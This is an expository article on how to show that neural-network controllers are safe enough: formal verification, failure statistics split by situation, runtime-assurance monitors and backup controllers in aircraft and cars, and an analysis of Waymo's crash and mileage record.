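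Unlike a test record, the calculation gives an upper limit on the failure probability that covers every input in the cells, including those nobody has tried. But the limit depends on the assumed movements of the other aircraft. If real pilots turn towards the drone ten times as often as the model predicts, the true collision probability could be well above the limit, so builders still need data about how other aircraft behave.

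### Why camera images are harder

Fink and colleagues report that current tools have verified networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs, including some that classify ordinary photographs. The largest are about a hundred times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but proofs about photograph classifiers usually cover much less. These proofs show that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of one particular photograph changes slightly.

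An ACAS Xu input is a list of physical quantities, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real encounters. An image from the lane-keeping camera described earlier consists of 60,000 numbers. If each may vary by 1 per cent, the range contains only images that look almost the same. When a pedestrian takes one step to the left, hundreds of pixels change by far more than that, so the new image falls outside the range. Nobody knows how to define the set of images that show a pedestrian somewhere in the road by setting limits on individual pixels.

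Dividing the inputs into ranges doesn't help either. Five inputs with ten ranges each give 100,000 cells, but 60,000 inputs with only two ranges each give 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to check.

Closed-loop analysis is also difficult because it requires a mathematical model that predicts the camera image from the car's position, the weather and everything in view. Some researchers have trained a second network to generate these images, but the resulting proof covers only the images that this network can produce, which might not include the one that causes an accident.

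The lack of a specification also limits formal verification. The ACAS Xu researchers knew what advice was correct because they had the original table, but a pedestrian detector has no equivalent. Formal verification therefore suits a network that receives a few measured quantities and has a clear task. Researchers at CERN, for example, have applied it to a network that regulates a cooling tower. Builders of a network that interprets a road scene have to rely mainly on statistics.

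### Dividing the operational profile

The simplest statistic is the share of test inputs that a network gets wrong. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this estimates the probability of failure per demand, provided that the tests contain each kind of input as often as real use does. If they do not, analysts can divide the operational profile into situations, estimate the failure probability in each, and add the results:

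P(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here w is the share of demands that occur in a situation and p is the failure probability there. Suppose a network decides when a car should brake for a pedestrian, and its builders test it on 125,100 realistic approaches:

| Situation | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Estimated failure probability | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 100,000 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.70 × 10⁻⁴ |
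| Clear night | 25% | 20,000 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rainy night | 4% | 5,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.80 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fog | 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 2.75 × 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. Rainy nights account for 4 per cent of use but 29 per cent of these failures, so improving the network for those conditions would be worthwhile.

The 100 tests in fog produced no failures, so fog adds nothing to the estimated total, but they only support an upper limit of 3 per cent on the failure rate in fog. If the true rate were that high, fog would add 3 × 10⁻⁴ and more than double the total. Another 900 failure-free tests in fog would reduce the most it could add to 0.3 × 10⁻⁴, whereas 900 more on clear days would change almost nothing. The builders can also recalculate the total for a foggier city without repeating the tests, as long as the failure probability within each situation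 stays the same.

Dividing the profile does not make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Suppose the builders run n tests without a failure and divide them among k situations in proportion to use. A situation with share w receives wn tests, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/(wn), and it contributes w × 3/(wn), or 3/n, to the overall limit. Adding all k contributions gives 3k/n, k times the limit for the tests taken as one record. With 100 situations, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ this way would take 3 billion tests instead of 30 million. The sum is pessimistic, since the true rate is unlikely to be at its limit in every situation.

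A proof can reduce the testing needed. Suppose analysts prove that a controller never fails in situations that make up 99.9 per cent of its use, and 3,000 failure-free tests limit the failure probability in the remaining situations to 10⁻³. The overall failure probability is at most about 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Showing this without the proof would take 3 million failure-free tests. This is a strong argument for giving a network a few measured inputs wherever the task allows it.

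Zhao and colleagues want to use evidence from development as well. They suggest that good data, careful training and robustness checks could justify a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴", and that conservative Bayesian inference could then combine this belief with a record of failure-free operation. They divide a network's error into three parts. The first comes from choosing a type of network that can't represent the right answer, and the second from imperfect training. Developers can try to reduce both to zero. The third remains even for the best possible classifier, for example because people disagree about what an image shows.

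This account explains clearly what development work is meant to achieve, but it doesn't supply the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe the link they draw between development activities and the error as an initial idea. The third part of the error also limits the comparison with fault-free software, because even a perfectly trained network would make some mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

### From an aircraft target to an error rate per image

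A builder also needs a target error rate. Pai's paper on the runway-sign detector derives one from the safety target for the whole aircraft. The system only assists pilots, who are supposed to see the signs themselves, so its failure is a minor condition with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. On a four-hour flight, this allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The fault tree assigns a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the network misses. Pai then halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, assuming that an average flight encounters two such signs.

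At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. With 12 images and a threshold of six detections, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of images and still meet the limit, if its errors are independent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin.

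The developers then have to show that the measured error rate is close to the true one. Pai uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent test images needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the acceptable chance that the difference is larger. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, n is 26,393 images, which is practical. But n grows with the square of the required precision, so measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁵ would take about 38 billion images. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods need fewer. The 3/t bound, for example, would require 300,000 images without an error to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ at 95 per cent confidence.

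The detector can tolerate such a high error rate partly because its failure is only a minor condition, but more because the formula assumes that errors in different images are independent. If the limit were a million times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per taxi operation, then by the same formula the network could still miss the sign in 1.6 per cent of images, about an eighth of the earlier rate. But the images of one sign are not independent. If one sign in a million is so faded that the network misses it in every image, the system fails 5,000 times as often as the stricter limit allows.

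Pai leaves out false alarms, which he acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic, and assumes that nothing else in view looks like a no-entry sign. An earlier study of the same system used a less exact formula and required only five detections. It allowed the network to miss the sign in 19 per cent of images, nearly twice Pai's figure. The same safety target can therefore lead to quite different requirements for the network.

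### CUBICS and its assumptions

Some of the data for these estimates could come from ordinary driving. A manufacturer can run a network in *shadow mode*, where it processes real sensor data but does not control the car. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for turning such data into a separate estimate for each situation and a measure of how much evidence supports each estimate.

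The method divides the operational design domain by features such as weather and time of day. If the network succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, its estimated success probability there is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. If the car's sensors suggest an 80 per cent chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs.

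Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that detects objects in road photographs. They counted each person in the images as one trial:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

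The network found fewer than one in four people in fog at dawn or dusk, compared with about two in three overall (first row). Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a shortage of data that calls for more testing or a restriction on use, but the results seem to show that the network does perform worse in these conditions. If the 22 trials were independent, the 95 per cent range for the detection rate would be about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the overall figure. However, several of those people may appear in the same photograph, in which case there are fewer than 22 independent trials.

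Combining separate estimates for each situation gives the same overall detection rate as pooling the data, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with few examples and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. A safety case that used the pooled figure would omit this extra uncertainty.

The network misses a third of all people, many of whom may be far away or partly hidden. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives a distant, hidden pedestrian the same weight as a nearby one in full view. A safety claim needs the probability that the car fails to brake in time, which depends on which people the network misses and for how long.

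The method also assumes that the failure probability is constant within each situation. This would be wrong if the network mostly missed people in dark clothing at night. Dividing the situations further would help, but ten features with three values each already produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Each result must also be labelled with the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the network's estimated performance in fog improved, although the network had not changed. Old results keep their full weight, so the estimate could remain high after performance had declined.

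Herd and colleagues accept that the overall figure covers only the situations on the list. An analyst could add a category for all other situations, but would have no failures to count in it and no reliable way to estimate how often those situations occur.

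## Surrounding a network with simpler components that can be justified

Engineers can also assume that a network will sometimes issue a dangerous command, and surround it with simpler equipment that stops the command from doing harm. Nuclear plants already have layers of this kind. One control system runs the plant efficiently, another intervenes if conditions start to become unsafe, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if neither is enough. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, so that system needs the strongest evidence.

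In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the *dependability* perspective, a safety case takes little or no credit for the network's good behaviour and relies on the architecture around it. Under the alternative, the *trustworthiness* perspective, the builder claims that careful training, testing and restrictions have made the network itself safe enough. Many cases fall between the two, because a builder can take partial credit for a good network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the choice as "safe use of AI" or "safe AI", and argue that the field is wrongly drifting towards "safe AI". They would treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside with software that people understand.

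### One control cycle

*Runtime assurance* is an arrangement in which a monitor checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. In its oldest form, the *simplex architecture*, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for each cycle, which amounts to this:

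command sent = the network's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe region; otherwise the backup's command

The safe region contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent the accident. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the backup is full braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it is in the safe region when the wall is at least that far away.

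Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, and the network keeps asking the car to accelerate towards the wall at 2 metres per second squared:

1. The car is 28 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. The monitor predicts that if the car obeys, it will be 25.99 metres away at 20.2 metres per second a tenth of a second later.
2. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/16, or 25.5 metres. The car could still stop, so the monitor lets the command through.
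3. In the next cycle, the same command would bring the car to 23.96 metres at 20.4 metres per second, from which it would need 26.0 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes fully.

The car now has 25.99 metres in which to stop and needs 25.5. The monitor accepts a command only if the backup can still stop the car afterwards, so there is enough room left when it rejects one. This holds for any network, however badly trained. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage for networks, whose operating records lose much of their value with every retraining.

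The argument depends on how hard the car can brake. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 102 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 17 metres per second. The builders must therefore know the weakest braking the car will ever have, or measure the grip as it drives.

A formula for an aircraft's safe region is usually too hard to find, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. It accepts the network's command only if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a state it can hold, such as a level circle in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction may be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

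The US Air Force has used this method on F-16 fighters since 2014, in a system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its backup maneuver is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was supervising a human pilot, but the calculation would be the same for a neural network.

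### Switching, correcting and blending

A monitor can often avoid full braking by choosing the safe command closest to the one the network requested, usually with a barrier function. In the third step above, braking at about 6.1 metres per second squared would have been enough to keep the car in the safe region.

Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can make the controls jump back and forth, which wears out equipment and alarms passengers. They say minimal correction avoids this but requires more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) partly contradicts this, reporting the same jumping in filters based on barrier functions, and favors switching where computing power is limited. A monitor can also blend the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks, but the same paper describes this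 continuous handover as difficult to verify.

### What independence is worth

Suppose a network issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in a million. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets the aviation target with a network that falls short of it by a factor of a million. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe commands come from a perception error that also misleads the monitor, such as a missed obstacle. The monitor misses all of these, so the rate is at least

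10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

The system is now 10,000 times worse, and a better monitor would make almost no difference. This is common-cause failure again, with the monitor in place of a redundant channel. For the shared errors to contribute at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, they must account for at most one unsafe command in a million.

As with the shared failures of redundant channels, operating experience cannot confirm a share this small. The monitor would have to catch 3 million unsafe commands without a miss, which would take 3 billion hours. Testers can feed the monitor millions of artificial unsafe commands in a simulator. This gives good evidence that its logic works when its information is correct, but not of how often real conditions cause the monitor and the network to fail together. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the failure probabilities "simplistic".

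A monitor simple enough to be fault-free supports a different calculation. Suppose an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that the monitor, including the information it receives, has no faults that could let an unsafe command through. Even if a faulty monitor missed every unsafe command, the rate of unsafe commands getting through would be at most 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. The assessor needs to assume only that the doubt about the monitor is unrelated to the estimate for the network, not that a faulty monitor fails independently of the network. The result is weaker than 10⁻⁹ but much easier to defend.

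The monitor's interventions are also useful data if someone logs and investigates them. Nobody did this with the Therac-20, so its interlocks hid the faults in its software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording lesser violations too. For example, if a car is supposed to keep one metre from pedestrians, frequent breaches can reveal a dirty sensor or a mistake in the safety case before anyone is hurt.

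### Monitors and filters in aircraft

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System research programme combined a neural network with a conventional controller on a modified F-15. The conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, using a model of the undamaged aircraft. If damage made the aircraft respond differently, the network learned in flight to add a correction. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built a tool that calculated a confidence interval around the network's output. In a simulated failure of a canard, a small surface in front of the wing, the interval widened sharply and then narrowed as the network adapted.

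In simulation, the network noticeably reduced the pitch disturbance after some canard failures but made no difference after others, which caused smaller disturbances. The confidence interval measured how uncertain the network's output was. It was not a safety monitor in the sense used above, because the interval can be narrow even when the output is wrong and the aircraft is in danger.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a later design with a proper switch. A network uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline. If a monitor finds a problem, it can switch to a simpler position estimator, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. One of its rules raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and stays large for about ten seconds. In that time, an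 aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off course drifts nearly 9 metres sideways, so whether the alarm comes soon enough depends on the width of the runway. The rule is also useless if the heading comes only from the network and is wrong. The design therefore lets the monitor use independent data, such as readings from redundant sensors. So far He and colleagues have reported only simulations.

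Certification rules were not written for neural networks surrounded by simpler components. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, for a neural-network controller whose output passes through a filter that makes minimal corrections. They found two criteria that builders could not easily meet by verifying the network directly. One requires a plan to verify every function, and the other requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards.

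For both, they replaced direct verification with an argument that every command passes through the filter and that the filter outputs only safe commands. The builders would have to support this argument with reviewed safety limits, validated models of the aircraft, bounds on disturbances such as wind, and a checked derivation of the barrier functions. The argument satisfied the first criterion but only part of the second, because a filter prevents only the hazards its limits describe. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary would not stop the network from wasting fuel. The work was done on paper and did not include a flight test.

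Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter in flight on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Over five flights in September 2024, the filter supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, this turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so the filter has to act at least that far from a boundary straight ahead. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrank.

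The aircraft completed all 14 tests and stayed within its altitude and position limits. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because its real response to commands was more complicated than the modeled one. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed between the pilot and the filter, and the filter sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

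A hostile pilot is a demanding substitute for a faulty network, though a network could fail in ways that no pilot would try. Fourteen successes are too few to show that failure is rare. Even if we count the small g-force violations as successes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of failure is about 19 per cent per test. The flights are more useful as a check on the model behind the filter. They revealed a specific error in it, which engineers can address with a wider margin or a better model.

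### Monitors that must perceive the road

A monitor that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary needs only the aircraft's position and motion, which conventional navigation equipment provides. A monitor for a car also needs the positions of pedestrians, and nobody has a reliable way to find them without machine learning. If the monitor gets these positions from the main network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of unsafe commands came from shared perception errors. If half of a car's unsafe commands came from such errors, the monitor would reduce the rate of unsafe commands only from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

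This is the main objection to trusting the architecture, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of it. They concede that the monitor may also need AI to perceive its surroundings. A monitor that uses only radar and emergency braking avoids this need but covers only some of the dangers. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side collisions at junctions.

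Bloomfield and Rushby's replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. One is to give the monitor an easier task and different sensors or perception software. The main network has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but a monitor could just detect that something is there and keep the car away from it. Such a monitor might have braked for the woman in Arizona whom the Uber test car detected but could not classify consistently.

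Different systems can still fail on the same difficult scene. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who fell under a Cruise driverless taxi that then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. They therefore claim only that a second, AI-based safety layer makes emergencies rarer, and they rely on a conventional backup for final protection. If the extra layer catches 99 per cent of the network's unsafe commands, the backup must act once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. The safety claim still depends on whether the backup can handle the remaining emergencies, including side collisions.

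Designers can also narrow the conditions in which each monitor works. Bloomfield and Rushby propose very small operating domains, each with its own backup. In slow traffic, the backup might be radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could look further ahead using conventionally processed camera images and slow the car. The car then needs a dependable way to recognise which domain it is in. Designers can go further and change the task. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians among traffic, so a conventional monitor may be enough.

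Builders can also design the network to produce outputs that conventional software can check. Planning a path through traffic is hard, but checking that a proposed path keeps a safe distance from a list of known objects takes only geometry and the laws of motion. The check relies on the list being accurate and complete, and no comparable calculation can confirm that an apparently empty road is empty. Checkable outputs therefore help with the network's decisions much more than with its perception.

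### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes too readily can be dangerous. Suppose it checks ten commands a second and wrongly rejects one safe command in a million. It checks 36,000 commands an hour, so it raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the network issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 false alarms for each real one. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 causes a fatal rear-end collision, the false alarms alone cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, 36 times the road target of 10⁻⁷.

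Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In taxiing simulations by He and colleagues, the aircraft strayed more than 30 feet from the centreline in almost every run, more than 40 feet in about half, and more than 50 feet in none. A monitor set at 40 feet would have interrupted about half the runs, while one set at 50 feet would have left less room for the fallback to work.

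The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. An intervention counted as a nuisance if it came 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A passenger who distrusts a driverless car cannot take over the driving, but an operator under commercial pressure could still loosen the monitor's settings.

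### When there is no safe state

The simplex argument works only if the backup can always reach a safe state. A train can usually do this by stopping, but a car that stops in a fast lane faces a different danger. Stopped cars can also endanger others. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services without necessarily being in an accident. An aircraft can circle while its fuel lasts, but then it has to land. The F-16 system does not act during landings, when the pilot intends to fly towards the ground.

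If the backup has to fly and land the aircraft, it must be a complete conventional controller with its own safety case. That may be practical where the network only improves efficiency, but it is much harder where the network does something that no conventional controller can do. NASA added the network to the F-15 to help after damage that the conventional controller's model did not cover. Switching the network off after such damage would return the pilot to a controller designed for the undamaged aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

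## What the operating record of driverless cars supports

Driverless taxis, which use machine learning for their core driving tasks, are the largest case so far of a company offering a learned system's operating record as evidence of its safety. By the end of June 2026, the US company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but not enough to show the same for deaths. The record supports much weaker conclusions about how safe the cars will be after the next software release or in the next city.

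### How many miles a direct test needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths. By the 3/t bound, with t in miles instead of hours, the cars must drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to support the claim that their rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

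Stronger claims need far more driving, while claims about injuries need far less:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many were on the road.

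Kalra and Paddock's formula for showing an improvement assumes that the number of deaths follows a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, the simplest version of the formula requires only 31 million miles of driving. But a car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 70 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, so passing the test would be very weak evidence of an improvement. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on the bell curve.

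### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's Safety Impact page compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company publishes rates and differences, from which we can work out approximate counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
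| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges in the last column, calculated from the counts, include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate. Even so, chance does not plausibly explain differences this large.

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller of the two records and on the size of the difference. Waymo makes this point in reply to people who object that a few hundred million miles is tiny beside the trillions that Americans drive each year. With 183 injury crashes against about 1,000, a larger sample of human driving would barely change the result.

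Waymo did the analysis itself, using the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its researchers published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but the result also depends on the choice of human benchmark.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

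Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 30 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, the appropriate benchmark is 5.2.

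Waymo also raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to account for under-reporting, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of these crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

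The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless-car company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. Using crashes per mile instead would understate the human crash rate by more than 40 per cent.

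Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. This keeps its crash counts comparable with the benchmark, but if a driverless car made two other drivers swerve into each other, the crash would not count. The traffic data are yearly averages, so the benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

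The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Insurance data help correct for the old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that included a separate benchmark for recent cars. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than recent cars and 92 per cent fewer than all cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so the study is only partly independent.

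*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that does not require mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all operators with the mix among human drivers. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes. In Waymo's data, collisions between vehicles at intersections account for about 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8 per cent of Waymo's. The comparison across all operators also finds a smaller share of these collisions among driverless cars, but it cannot show how often those cars crash.

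### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The category of serious injury or death contains only three crashes, so at most three of those in the comparison were fatal. Each possible number gives a different upper limit on the rate:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to support 1.09 |
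|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even without a fatal crash, the record to June falls just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. The fleet would have passed that figure in early July at the pace Waymo reported in an earlier update, more than 4 million miles a week. The comparison is rough because the national rate is based on deaths rather than fatal crashes, and it includes freeways and motorcycles. To support a tenfold improvement on the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 13 years at the same pace.

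There is also indirect evidence about deaths. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion as serious-injury crashes, Waymo's death rate would be about a twentieth of the human one. Waymo points out that its cars avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with a simulated Waymo. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

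This evidence makes a lower death rate likely, but it comes from crashes that human drivers caused. A driverless car might rarely hurt anyone in ordinary traffic and still have an unusual fault that kills people when it appears. The simulated crashes could not reveal such a fault unless one of them triggered it.

The mileage required also depends on the choice of benchmark. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If we remove those deaths, and ignore the small share of miles that people drive drunk, the human rate falls to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take about 466 million miles without a death.

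### Adding prior confidence to the mileage

An assessor with good reasons to trust the design can accept a shorter record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In place of fault-freedom they use an engineering goal, ε, which in their example is a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal has a rate just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to support. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

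θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With p at the human rate and θ = 0.9, confidence reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. In a group of 1,000 car designs, θ = 0.9 means that 900 meet the goal. About 893 of those would complete 69 million miles without a death, but so would 47 of the 100 others, so 95 per cent of the 940 that pass meet the goal. If θ is 0.1, the test must cover 476 million miles.

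By the same formula, 271.3 million miles without a death would be enough for an assessor who was about 50 per cent confident, before the car had driven anywhere, that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a strong belief to start with.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with θ = 0.9, it would take 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. For the human rate of 1.09, their method gives about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 69 million if nobody had died. The increase is so large because they allow for the possibility that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, perhaps once in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death would be strong evidence that the car had missed the goal. If the assessor could show that even the best car would have at least one fatal crash in 10¹¹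 miles, perhaps from a burst tyre, the requirement would fall to about 710 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In a car, though, such subsystems may need machine learning to find pedestrians. The calculation also assumes that the software is finished, that conditions do not change, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next.

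They relax the first two assumptions by considering a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is at least as safe:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the old version met the goal and is less confident about the new one. A developer who wants to reuse an old record therefore needs very good evidence that the change did no harm.

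Companies cannot get this evidence from a falling number of *disengagements*, the occasions during testing when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues explain that the number depends on the drivers as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over unnecessarily, while one who trusts the car may miss a real danger. Even if failures really are becoming rarer, the latest update could have made the car worse.

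### Software releases, remote helpers and new cities

Waymo's headline figures combine every software and hardware release since it began driving without anyone at the wheel. Waymo says researchers commonly group versions of a safety technology this way, and that dividing the miles by release would make the statistics less precise. It adds that recent releases account for most of the total because the fleet has grown.

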